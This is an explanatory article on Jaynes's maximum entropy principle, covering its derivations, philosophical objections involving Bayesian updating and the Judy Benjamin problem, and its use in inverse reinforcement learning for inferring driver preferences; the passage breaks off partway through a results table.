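# Jaynes's maximum entropy principle and its uses in AI inference and alignment

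## What the principle says and the arguments for it

The maximum entropy principle is a rule for assigning probabilities when information is incomplete. Many probability distributions usually fit what a person knows, and the rule is to choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed it in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) as a new foundation for statistical mechanics, the part of physics that explains heat and pressure through the probabilities of microscopic states. It has since been used in other fields, including astronomy and medical diagnosis. AI researchers use it to infer what people want from what they do, and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has built on it in a theory of the concepts that different minds are likely to share.

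### The rule, worked on a die

Jaynes took the idea of entropy from Claude Shannon, who had introduced it in 1948 to study communication. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts that Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student, and that by 1956 he ranked it with the discovery of the Dirac equation. If an outcome has probability p(i), its surprise is −log p(i): large for rare outcomes, zero for certain ones. Entropy is the average surprise,

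H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i).

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair die has an entropy of log 6, or 1.792 nats, the maximum for six outcomes. A die that always lands on 6 has an entropy of zero.

Information enters as a constraint, a condition that the distribution must satisfy. Usually it fixes the expected value of some quantity (how anyone comes to know an expected value is contested). Jaynes's standard example is a die whose expected value is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die. Many distributions fit if a forecaster knows only this. For example, the die could land only on 4 and 5, equally often, or it could land on 1 in 30% of rolls and on 6 in the rest. Jaynes would object that these distributions include claims for which the forecaster has no evidence, such as that the die never lands on 3. He called the highest-entropy distribution "maximally noncommittal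 with regard to missing information."

Finding it is an exercise in calculus. The task is to maximize H(p) subject to Σ p(i) = 1 and Σ i·p(i) = 4.5. Attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, α to the first and λ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each p(i) to zero:

−log p(i) − 1 + α + λi = 0.

Solving for p(i) gives

p(i) = exp(λi)/Z, with Z = Σ exp(λi).

The partition function Z absorbs the multiplier α and makes the probabilities sum to one. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so the maximum is unique. The remaining unknown, λ, must make the average 4.5, and a numerical search gives a value of about 0.371.

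| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Maximum entropy, average 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Each number is about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it. The constraint lowers the entropy to 1.614 nats, which is 0.178 nats less than a fair die's.

That difference is itself a useful quantity. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, measures how far a distribution p departs from a starting distribution q:

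D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)).

When q is uniform over six faces, D(p‖q) equals log 6 − H(p), so maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing the departure from uniform. In the general form of the rule, q can be any distribution, and we minimize D(p‖q) under the constraints. The solutions have the form p(x) = q(x) exp(λ·f(x))/Z, where f is the vector of quantities whose expected values are fixed. A set of distributions of this form is called an exponential family. Continuous quantities require a starting distribution q because their plain entropy depends on the choice of coordinates.

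Fitting the family exp(λi)/Z by maximum likelihood to rolls that average 4.5 gives the same table without using entropy. The average log-likelihood is 4.5λ − log Z, which peaks where the model's average is also 4.5. The "maximum entropy classifiers" of machine learning apply this method to the probabilities of labels given features, and they are the same models as multinomial logistic regression.

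Jaynes mainly wanted to apply the principle to physics. The derivation for the die also works for a gas, with energy states in place of faces and average energy in place of the average roll. It yields the canonical distribution of statistical mechanics, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Physicists had tried to justify this distribution with further assumptions about matter, such as ergodicity, roughly the idea that a system left alone long enough passes through all its available states. Jaynes concluded that the theory needs none of these assumptions, because physics only has to supply the correct list of states and their properties, and the rest follows from inference.

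Jaynes went further, writing that the results are the best estimates available on the given information, whether or not experiment bears them out. This makes the rule hard to refute, since a failed prediction can always be blamed on a missing constraint. It also means that experimental success cannot fully justify the rule. Its defenders have needed another kind of argument, and they have relied mainly on three.

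### Counting

In 1962 Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a derivation that makes no mention of uncertainty or information. Cut the total probability into a large number N of equal crumbs, each worth 1/N, and throw them blindfolded into six equal buckets, one for each face. If the resulting distribution does not average 4.5, empty the buckets and start again. A result with n₁ crumbs in the first bucket, n₂ in the second and so on can come about in

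W = N!/(n₁! n₂! … n₆!)

ways, so the most probable acceptable result is the one with the largest W. For large N, Stirling's approximation (log N! ≈ N log N − N) turns (log W)/N into −Σ (nᵢ/N) log (nᵢ/N). That is the entropy, and nobody had to put it in by hand.

*Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) explains that the same count applies to real rolls. Four rolls average 4.5 if they add up to 18. The faces 3, 4, 5 and 6 can appear in 24 orders, while two 4s and two 5s can appear in only 6. The gap grows exponentially with the number of rolls, N. If the frequencies in one group of sequences have an entropy lower by ΔH than those in another, the first group is smaller by a factor of roughly exp(NΔH).

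Jaynes's concentration theorem quantifies this. For each sequence of N rolls that satisfies the constraints, let ΔH be the maximum entropy minus the entropy of the sequence's frequencies. For large N, 2NΔH follows a chi-squared distribution over these sequences, with n − m − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of outcomes and m the number of constraints apart from normalization. The die has 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, and the 95% point of that distribution is 9.49. So 95% of the sequences of 1,000 rolls that average 4.5 have frequencies with an entropy within 0.005 of the maximum, 1.614, and all but about one in ten thousand come within 0.012.

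The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that a result about the long run, such as a thousand rolls of a die, does not by itself justify a rule for the short run, such as a single roll. Part of this objection concerns how long the run must be, and there has been progress on that part. In *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011) point out that earlier theorems were asymptotic, did not indicate the size of the hidden constants, and assumed constraints that hold exactly. Their own theorems allow a tolerance on the constraints and give an explicit sequence length N beyond which at least a chosen fraction of the sequences have frequencies within a chosen distance of the maximum entropy ones. Some concentration is visible even in very small cases. Of the 243 ways to put five balls into three bins, more than half have one of the six frequency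 patterns nearest to uniform.

Explicit bounds do not answer the other part of the complaint, which asks why frequencies across imaginary sequences should guide a bet on one roll. The natural reply, that all sequences with the right average are equally probable, works only for a roll picked from the run that produced the average. The probability of a 6 on that roll equals the average frequency of 6s across those sequences, which is close to 0.347 for a long sequence. The reply does not extend to the next roll, because treating all sequences as equally probable before learning the average amounts to assuming a fair die with independent rolls. On that assumption, roll 1,001 comes up 6 with probability one in six, whatever the first thousand averaged.

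Wallis's argument has a similar difficulty, because it requires buckets of equal size. If bucket i has size q(i), the most probable result minimizes D(p‖q) instead of maximizing Shannon entropy. Korbel makes the more general point that different ways of counting yield different entropies. One of his examples is a process that can only step down a ladder of states until it reaches the bottom and restarts. With equal starting weights on the states, counting the process's possible histories leads to Zipf's law, in which the frequency of state i is proportional to 1/i, and the quantity maximized is not Shannon entropy. Counting therefore yields an entropy only after someone has decided which cases are equally probable.

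### The worst case

A forecaster might care only about the loss from a bad forecast, not about sequences. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid built a general theory on this idea in 2004, in the form of a game. The forecaster announces a distribution over the six faces. An opponent then chooses the real distribution, which can be any with a mean of 4.5. The die is rolled once, and the forecaster incurs the log loss, −log p(i), where p(i) is the probability that the forecast gave to the face that came up. Doyle's *Why maximize entropy?* (1982) gives a short proof for this particular loss.

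The proof is short for the die. The maximum entropy forecast gives face i probability exp(λi)/Z, so its loss on that face is log Z − λi, or 3.283 − 0.371i. This loss is linear in i, so the expected loss depends on the real distribution only through its average. When the average is 4.5, the expected loss is 3.283 − 0.371 × 4.5 = 1.614, whichever distribution the opponent chooses. For example, it is the same for a die that lands only on 4 and 5 as for one that lands only on 1 and 6.

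Every other forecast has a worse worst case. The opponent can choose the maximum entropy distribution as the real one, and the other forecast's expected loss is then 1.614 plus the relative entropy from the real distribution to that forecast, which is positive. The maximum entropy forecast is therefore the minimax choice. A uniform forecast has a loss of 1.792 whatever happens. A forecast that splits its probability equally between 4 and 5 has a loss of only 0.693 if it is right, but an infinite loss the first time a 6 appears.

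The minimax forecast depends on the loss function. If the forecaster is instead scored by quadratic loss, the sum of squared differences between the forecast and what happened (counting the face that came up as 1 and the others as 0), the minimax forecast for a die that averages 4.5 is (0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310). This forecast also has the same expected loss against every permitted die, and it maximizes a different "entropy", 1 − Σ p(i)². Grünwald and Dawid showed that this pattern is general. For any loss function, the entropy of a distribution can be defined as the lowest expected loss that someone who knew the distribution could achieve. Under fairly broad conditions, maximizing that entropy leads to the minimax choice for that loss.

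Doyle credits Roger Rosenkrantz with the argument that the logarithm is roughly the only payment under which someone who knows the real distribution always does best by reporting it. Quadratic loss rewards honesty too, so the logarithm is special only among losses that depend solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and only when there are three or more outcomes. I find no reason in the game itself to insist on that restriction, though log loss has practical advantages. Losses on independent rolls add up, and they correspond to the length of a message in data compression. A gambler or a doctor whose mistakes have different consequences has no obvious reason to use Shannon's entropy.

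Another objection is that no opponent chose the die to hurt the forecaster, and someone who knows how cheats usually load dice can expect a loss below 1.614. A defender can accept this, because a minimax forecast guarantees a limit on expected loss and need not be the best on average. But that guarantee depends on the constraint being correct. If the real average is 4, the forecast built for 4.5 has an expected loss of 1.799, slightly worse than assigning each face a probability of one in six.

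### Consistency

John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried in 1980 to avoid both equally probable cases and losses. They asked what any sensible method of inference from constraints would have to respect, and put down four requirements:

- **Uniqueness.** The method yields one answer.
- **Invariance.** Relabelling the outcomes, or changing coordinates, relabels the answer and does nothing else.
- **System independence.** Given separate information about two independent systems, it makes no difference whether one treats them separately or together.
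- **Subset independence.** Given separate information about disjoint groups of outcomes, say the low faces and the high faces of a die, it makes no difference whether one treats each group by itself or all of them at once.

Shore and Johnson concluded that the only method that qualifies is to minimize relative entropy or, when the prior is uniform, to maximize Shannon's entropy. If that were right, their argument would be much stronger than the other two, since anyone who wanted to use a different rule would have to reject one of four rather mild demands.

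Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, disputed this. His finding was that the requirements leave a whole family of rules standing. Each member maximizes

U(p) = (Σ p(i)^r)^(1/(1−r))

for some fixed r greater than zero. As r approaches 1, this gives the same answers as Shannon's entropy. At r = 2 it comes down to minimizing Σ p(i)², and for a die that averages 4.5 the result is again (0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310), the forecast that quadratic loss favours. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, went through the proof again and confirmed the family, adding as an explicit fifth requirement that the answer be uniform when there is no information at all.

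The problem is with system independence. Suppose we know only that each of two dice averages 4. Shannon's entropy makes the dice independent, so the probability of any pair of faces is the product of their separate probabilities. The r = 2 rule passes in the sense that it gives each die the same probabilities whether the dice are treated jointly or separately. But it also produces a correlation of about −0.09 between them, even though we have no information about how they are related. (If each die averaged 4.5, the r = 2 formula for the pair would produce negative probabilities.)

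Shore and Johnson's proof excludes such correlations because it assumes that the joint answer is a product. Jizba and Korbel object that this goes beyond the stated axiom. The lack of a constraint on an interaction is not evidence that no interaction exists. They argue that deriving Shannon's entropy alone takes a further axiom, "strong system independence", which explicitly requires the product form. In one of their examples, from quantum physics, a pair of two-state particles is subject to a certain constraint on their joint behaviour. Shannon's entropy leads to the conclusion that the particles are entangled, even over a range of values where an unentangled state fits the data just as well. Rules with r of 2 or more avoid that conclusion.

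Caticha and Giffin (2006) had already replied to Uffink in *Updating Probabilities*. They start from systems known to be independent, so that only product distributions are candidates, and agree that every member of the family passes for a pair of identical systems. They argue against the rest of the family from universality. If entropy is a general tool of reasoning, it has to work for every combination of systems, and two systems that required different values of r could not be combined consistently. A single value must therefore apply to all systems, and they conclude that it is the one that gives the logarithm. Determining that value requires a case with a known answer, such as long runs of independent rolls, where counting leads to Shannon's formula.

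The argument is strong against anyone who wants to choose r separately for each problem and still call the result logic, but weaker against those who never wanted a universal rule. Korbel, a participant in the dispute who reviewed it in 2026, holds that the original axioms permit the whole family. He thinks the product form is appropriate when the information supplied includes independence, but that two separate averages alone do not justify assuming it. In his view, the choice of entropy should depend on the structure of the system being studied. He also describes a parallel exchange in which Pressé and colleagues argued that the alternative entropies introduce biases the data do not warrant. Constantino Tsallis, after whom one of the alternatives is named, replied that their reading of the axioms may not suit strongly correlated systems.

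For ordinary dice, I think the universal side has the stronger argument. Hardly anyone would infer from two averages that dice in different rooms are correlated, so a method that produces such a correlation has added information that the averages don't contain. Where the parts of a system are likely to interact, independence is also an assumption, and the axioms as Shore and Johnson stated them do not establish it.

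## Conflicts with Bayesian updating and dependence on description

Bayesians already have a rule for changing their probabilities. On learning that an event E has occurred, they discard everything incompatible with E and scale up what remains in proportion. This rule, conditionalization, does not directly cover learning an expected value, because an expected value is not an event among the outcomes of a roll. Defenders of maxent present it as an extension that fills the gap, and the two rules do agree when the information is simply that E occurred. In that case the only constraint is p(E) = 1, and every distribution p that satisfies it obeys

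D(p‖q) = D(p‖q(·|E)) + log(1/q(E)),

where q(·|E) is the starting distribution conditional on E. The last term is the same for every such p, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q(·|E). Minimizing relative entropy therefore gives the same answer as conditionalizing. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, goes further and treats Bayes' rule as a special case of one entropic method that handles events and expected values alike.

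Seidenfeld found a simple case in which maxent conflicts with conditionalization. A forecaster knows only that a die's expected value is 3.5, so maxent gives each face a probability of one sixth. The forecaster then learns that the roll was odd. Conditionalization gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of one third each, which lowers the expected value to 3. Maximizing entropy under both pieces of information keeps the expected value at 3.5 and gives 1, 3 and 5 probabilities of 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. A 5 is now more than twice as probable as a 1, although the forecaster has learned nothing that favours high faces.

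Jaynes's own practice avoids this result. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) considers an impurity atom that may occupy any of n sites in a crystal. He uses maxent to turn earlier X-ray results into a prior over the sites, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it on new neutron-scattering data. If the forecaster divides the work in the same way, the value 3.5 describes what was known before the roll and no longer applies once the forecaster learns that the roll was odd. The tilted answer would be right if an informant who already knew that the roll was odd reported an expected value of 3.5. The forecaster therefore can't settle the answer from the two statements "the expected value is 3.5" and "the roll was odd" without also knowing which of them still holds.

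### From an average to an expected value

An informant seldom supplies the expected values that maxent uses as constraints. In Jaynes's crystal example, X-ray experiments showed that a certain function of the atom's position had averaged 0.3 over many previous instances. Jaynes then required its expected value for the next atom to be 0.3. This step from data to constraint is called the constraint rule. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, found Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory. Other ways of building constraints from data lead to very different maxent probabilities. Uffink also found that the choice of method matters a great deal to whether maxent conflicts with conditionalization.

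The constraint rule can go wrong with small samples. If two rolls of a die both come up 6, the average is 6, and the only distribution with that expected value makes a 6 certain on the next roll. In *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, Porta Mana (2017) discusses two rolls that average 5. They must have been a 4 and a 6 or two 5s, yet the maxent distribution gives faces 1, 2 and 3 a combined probability of 13%. It does no better for a third roll, giving a 6 a probability of 0.478 when Porta Mana would still say one in six.

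Large samples remove this problem, but others remain. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, points out that matching the expected value to the observation seems natural mainly because people picture distributions with a single sharp peak. Some maxent models of random networks have two peaks, with the expected value in the gap between them. Such a model matches the observed average but makes a network like the observed one extremely improbable.

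### Turning the constraint into an event

The forecaster could conditionalize on expected values if they were events. This would need a larger space of possibilities that included the expected values an informant might report. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved in 1971 that maxent agrees with conditionalization in such a space only in a degenerate case.

The reason is that present probabilities must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to have later. Suppose a forecaster gives each face of a die a probability of one in six, and thinks reports of 4.5 and 2.5 are equally likely. Maxent gives face 6 a probability of 0.347 after the report of 4.5 and 0.054 after the report of 2.5, which average to 0.20, not 0.167. Changing the possible reports or their weights does not remove the mismatch, because the probabilities form a strictly convex curve across the faces under every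 maxent distribution except the uniform one. An average of such curves is also strictly convex, so it cannot equal one sixth at all six faces. The forecaster must therefore have given probability one to a report of 3.5. Seidenfeld concluded that maxent is not a genuine extension of conditionalization.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had proposed a suitable larger space in 1985, consisting of all sequences of N rolls, each equally probable. If the forecaster keeps only the sequences that average about 5, the shares of the six faces approach the maxent distribution, (0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255, 0.478), as N grows. Shalizi explains this through Sanov's theorem, which describes how fast unusual samples become rare. When the rolls come from a uniform distribution, the probability of seeing frequencies close to p shrinks roughly as exp(−N·D(p‖uniform)). Among sequences with the required average,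 the frequencies therefore concentrate near the maxent values, as Jaynes found by counting. Shalizi infers that maxent is a shortcut for exact probability calculations in special circumstances, not a logic of induction.

This reconciliation is sound, but like the counting argument, it applies only to rolls within the sample. A fair die has less than one chance in 10⁷⁷ of averaging 4.5 or more over 1,000 rolls. Anyone who saw such a run would conclude that the die was loaded, but a forecaster who began by treating all sequences as equally probable can't draw that conclusion.

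Yu (2025) defends Skyrms against Seidenfeld in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*. Almost all very long sequences in Skyrms's space average close to 3.5, so the near-certainty that Friedman and Shimony derived is to be expected. Yu argues that it does not prevent learning, because probability one in an infinite space does not rule out the alternatives, and the forecaster can still condition on an average of 5. Yu's main point is that every enlarged space implies some prior over the evidence. For example, a space of all possible loadings of the die, weighted equally, also gives each face an initial probability of one in six, but it spreads probability widely over the possible expected values. If an implied prior is a fault, then all such spaces share it, and conditionalization cannot handle expected values at all.

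Yu is right that every enlargement involves such commitments, but some have worse consequences than others. With Skyrms's prior, past rolls never change the forecast for the next one. Giving equal weight to all loadings lets past rolls change the forecast, but the result no longer matches maxent exactly. Learning that the long-run average is 4.5 then gives a 5 a probability of 0.261, where maxent gives 0.240.

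Porta Mana identifies a prior that does lead to maxent for the next roll, at least approximately. The forecaster treats the order of the rolls as irrelevant, which amounts to treating the die as having unknown long-run frequencies p. The prior weight on p is proportional to exp(−L·D(p‖q)), where q is a reference distribution, such as the uniform one. The number L measures how strongly the forecaster expects frequencies near q, roughly as if L earlier rolls had pointed that way. What the forecaster should then expect of the next roll depends on how L compares with the number of observed rolls, N:

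- If L is much larger than N, the observed average hardly matters and the next roll keeps the distribution q.
- If L is large but N is much larger still, the next roll approaches the maxent distribution.

The second case avoids the Friedman–Shimony theorem only because it is approximate, since a larger L also means more initial confidence that the die is fair. Maxent is also a poor approximation when there are more possible outcomes than observations. Porta Mana concludes that maxent is not a principle, because a different prior would give a different result. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, also place maxent within Bayes' theorem, with direct observations entering through the likelihood and information about expected values restricting the prior.

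### Judy Benjamin

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a case in 1981 that involves no sample. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue army, is lost during war games. The terrain has a Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. Before her radio goes dead, her headquarters tells her that it cannot be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. The problem is to determine what probability she should now assign to being in Blue territory.

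Most people answer that it is still 1/2, because the message only concerned positions within Red. Minimizing relative entropy gives a different answer. Let b be the new probability of Blue. The relative entropy from the old distribution splits into two parts,

D = [b log(b/0.5) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/0.5)] + (1 − b)·d,

where d is the relative entropy of a 3:1 split from an even one, or 0.131. The part in square brackets is smallest at b = 0.5. The other part is a charge for the uneven split, in proportion to the probability of Red, so moving some probability to Blue reduces it. The minimum is at b = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), which is 0.533.

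| | Blue HQ | Blue Second | Red HQ | Red Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Minimum relative entropy | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.351 | 0.117 |
| Blue unchanged | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Any odds other than 1:1 make d positive, so Blue becomes more probable whether the message favours Red Headquarters or Red Second Company. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, ask what Judy should think if she knows that a message with uneven odds is coming. She would have to raise her probability of Blue before hearing it. This is the Friedman–Shimony problem again, because her possible later probabilities do not average to her present one.

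Van Fraassen credits Peter Williams with a good argument for the relative entropy answer. As the odds in favour of Red Headquarters grow without limit, the message comes to mean that Judy is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditionalizing on that leaves three equally probable quadrants, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. The relative entropy answer rises smoothly to 2/3 as the odds grow, but someone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for all finite odds has to jump to 2/3 at the limit. Van Fraassen took this jump as decisive against the intuitive answer.

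Grove and Halpern reply that the message is a fact about what headquarters believes, and Judy can condition on that. In their model she is uncertain which distribution over the four quadrants headquarters holds, and she gives equal weight to all of them. Under this prior, headquarters' probability for Blue is independent of its odds within Red. Judy trusts headquarters and adopts the average of the probabilities it might hold, so her probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever odds she hears. Even extreme odds do not make it jump, because an announced probability of one means only that headquarters is very close to certain, which differs from telling her outright that she is not in a given quadrant.

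Grove and Halpern list the several assumptions the model needs. For instance, headquarters could only have sent messages of this form, and "equal weight" depends on how one parameterizes the distributions. Such details can change the probability of Blue even when the odds within Red stay the same. Suppose headquarters has a report that is a third as likely if Judy is in Red Second Company as if she is anywhere else. Conditionalizing on it gives odds of 3:1 for Red Headquarters over Red Second Company, and a probability of 0.6 for Blue. If the report is instead three times as likely in Red Headquarters as anywhere else, the odds are still 3:1, but the probability of Blue is 1/3.

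Even 0.533, the maxent answer, fits one account of how headquarters learned the odds. Yu notes that Anubav Vasudevan defended this answer in 2020 by enlarging the space, as Skyrms did. If thousands of patrols are dropped at random and those in Red turn out to be split 3:1, then slightly fewer than half of the patrols are probably in Red, because an uneven split is less improbable in a smaller group. The expected share in Blue approaches 0.533. Nothing in van Fraassen's story indicates that headquarters learned the odds this way. Grove and Halpern sensibly conclude that Judy has to think about where the message came from, and that no mechanical rule can do this for her.

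### How to divide the possibilities

All these examples assume a given list of outcomes. Seidenfeld compared dividing a die's outcomes into six cases with dividing them into fourteen. Fourteen equally probable cases can't be split equally among six faces, so a forecaster with no other information assigns the faces different probabilities when using the finer list than when using the six-case one.

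Continuous quantities make this worse. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 2 cm. With no further constraint, plain entropy is highest for a uniform distribution over side length, which gives a probability of 0.5 that the side is under 1.5 cm. But the cubes have volumes between 1 and 8 cm³, and a side of 1.5 cm means a volume of 3.375 cm³, so a uniform distribution over volume gives the same event a probability of only 0.34. Relative entropy avoids the contradiction if the starting distribution q changes along with the coordinates, which is how the rule satisfies Shore and Johnson's invariance axiom, but the forecaster still has to find q.

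Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give examples in which maxent assigns different probabilities under two descriptions that both seem reasonable. If an object can only be described as colourful or not, maxent gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and each of these is a separate proposition, the probability is 7/8. Given that half of all birds fly, maxent gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird when the basic terms are "bird" and "fly", and 2/3 when they are "bird" and "flying bird".

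Halpern and Koller proved that a method that gives the same answer under every reasonable description would be very weak. Given only information that certain things are true or false, it could do essentially nothing beyond logical deduction. It also could not assume that two propositions are independent when nothing suggests a connection between them. For example, if one knows only that at least 90% of birds fly, deduction alone yields no useful conclusion about red birds, because it cannot treat their colour as irrelevant.

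This result makes representation dependence a weaker objection to maxent in particular, since any method that goes much beyond deduction will share the problem. It also shows that a fully representation-independent method must give up one of maxent's attractions, which is that it sensibly treats two unrelated dice as independent by default. As a compromise, Halpern and Koller construct methods that are invariant only under a class of changes of representation, which someone has to choose. The class might allow "colourful" to become "red, blue or green" but not allow "red" to become "sparrow".

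### Where the starting distribution comes from

Jaynes accepted in 1968 that maxent alone does not settle continuous problems. To address this, he started from a requirement he thought indisputable, that we should assign the same prior probabilities in two problems where we have the same prior information. If changing the units or the origin gives a problem that is equivalent given our information, the prior must have the same form in both. Jaynes called this the method of transformation groups.

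For an unknown length s, the argument takes a few lines. Let f(s) be the prior density for someone who measures in centimetres. Someone who uses another unit records the number as instead of s, where a is the conversion factor. If neither has any information about the scale, both should use the same function f, and both should give the same probability to the same range of lengths. So

f(s) = a·f(as) for every a,

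which holds only if f(s) is proportional to 1/s. This removes the contradiction for the cubes, because a density proportional to 1/s for the side implies a density proportional to 1/V for the volume V. Cut off at the factory's limits, both give a probability of 0.585 that the side is under 1.5 cm. The result serves as the starting distribution q, and maxent then takes in any further constraints.

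Choosing the symmetry still requires judgment. Knowing that the sides lie between 1 and 2 cm is already knowledge about scale, and someone must decide that nothing more is known about it. In many problems, no transformation obviously leaves the situation unchanged. Jaynes claimed full objectivity only for "a certain class of problems", and only for testable information, meaning information that a proposed distribution can be unambiguously checked against. He also left it to the user to include everything relevant, and thought that failures to do so could be instructive. For example, classical statistical mechanics gave the wrong heat capacities around 1900, and the missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels.

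The philosopher Jon Williamson offers a more general defence in *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010), based on three norms. Degrees of belief should be probabilities. They should be calibrated to evidence, above all to known physical chances. Beyond that, they should equivocate as far as possible, as measured by entropy, between the basic outcomes that the agent's language can express. An agent who receives new evidence works out the constraints again and equivocates within them, rather than conditionalizing. Where the two methods give different results, Williamson holds that the agent should not conditionalize.

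The results in the hard cases therefore depend mostly on calibration. For Seidenfeld's die, the agent must decide whether an expected value of 3.5 still constrains belief about a roll known to be odd. For a run of observations, it must decide how closely belief should follow the average. Caticha similarly says that a rational agent must use judgment before accepting a constraint. Williamson's norm of equivocation also depends on the agent's language, so two agents with the same explicit evidence but different vocabularies can end up with different probabilities. He accepts this because, in his view, a language that has proved useful already carries information about which distinctions matter.

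## Inferring what people want from what they do

Maxent also works when each outcome is a whole history, a record of what a system does from start to finish, rather than a single event such as one roll of a die. Jaynes called the entropy of a distribution over histories its caliber. *Maximum Caliber* (Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues, 2017) reviews the method. The constraints fix averages along a history, such as a rate of flow, and each history's probability is again an exponential of the constrained quantities.

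If we know only the average number of flips in a two-state system with N chances to flip, maximum entropy assigns a history with k flips the probability exp(αk)/Z, where α is the Lagrange multiplier. Each chance contributes a factor of exp(α) if the system flips and 1 if it does not, so Z = (1 + exp(α))^N and the probability of a history is a product of N separate terms. The flips are therefore independent, each with probability exp(α)/(1 + exp(α)). If the average is 20 flips in 100 chances, that probability is 0.2.

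The flips are independent in this model because no constraint links one to another, but this assumption may be false. A particle that tends to rest after each flip could have the same average but quite different timing. Marzen, Wu and colleagues (2010), in *An equivalence between a Maximum Caliber analysis ... and the Ising model*, also fixed the average state, which allows the system to favour one side. They used these two averages to predict the fluctuations of simulated trajectories of 100,000 steps, and the predictions agreed well with the data.

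The choice of constraint also determines how much memory the model has. If we fix only the average time spent in each state, the state at each step is independent of the one before. *Markov processes follow from the principle of Maximum Caliber* (2011) proves that if we fix the average number of transitions of each kind, the result is a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. When such a model fails, Dixit and colleagues, like Jaynes, attribute the failure to the premises rather than the maximization. This defence matters more when the histories are sequences of human actions.

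### From paths to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function, a score for states or actions, that would explain it. This is appealing because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. For example, a good driver trades off time, safety, stress and fuel without being able to say exactly how much of one they would give up for another.

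Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, which makes it difficult to infer the right one. A reward of zero everywhere explains all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Other differences between reward functions do change the best policy, though perhaps only in situations the demonstrator never met.

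Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng found a partial way around this in 2004. Suppose that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns. Two drivers whose routes have the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. An imitator who matches the demonstrator's average features therefore does as well as the demonstrator, even without knowing what the demonstrator values. But many distributions over routes have the same average features, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them.

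Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the one with the highest entropy. They required the model's expected features to equal the average features of the demonstrated paths, and maximized entropy over paths under that constraint. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path))/Z,

where f(path) lists the path's features. This is the die again, with paths in place of faces and θ in place of λ. The new step is one of interpretation. Ziebart and colleagues treat the multipliers θ as the demonstrator's reward weights, so that θ·f(path) is the reward and a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it would make all paths equally probable, and drivers who avoid left turns do not behave like that.

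We fit θ by maximum likelihood, as we did for the die. The gradient is the observed average features minus the expected features under the current model. If drivers average three left turns per trip and the expected number under the model is five, the weight on left turns goes down. A city has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each junction. These sums give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass then gives the expected use of each road.

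The observed averages come from a finite sample, which caused trouble for the constraint rule earlier. One remedy here is to require the constraints to hold only within a margin of error. This adds a penalty on large weights to the fit, and the penalty is stronger for features whose averages are less certain.

An example from the same paper shows how this model differs from one that chooses action by action. Three routes with the same reward lead from A to B. Route 3 leaves A by one road, while routes 1 and 2 share another road and divide later. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits its probability evenly at A, so route 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each, and the split is different on the way back. In such a model, the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable, because a route loses probability whenever it passes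 a junction with attractive alternatives.

### The taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on what was then the largest set of demonstrations used for IRL. They collected GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They described the road network's more than 300,000 segments by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

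| Model | Route distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
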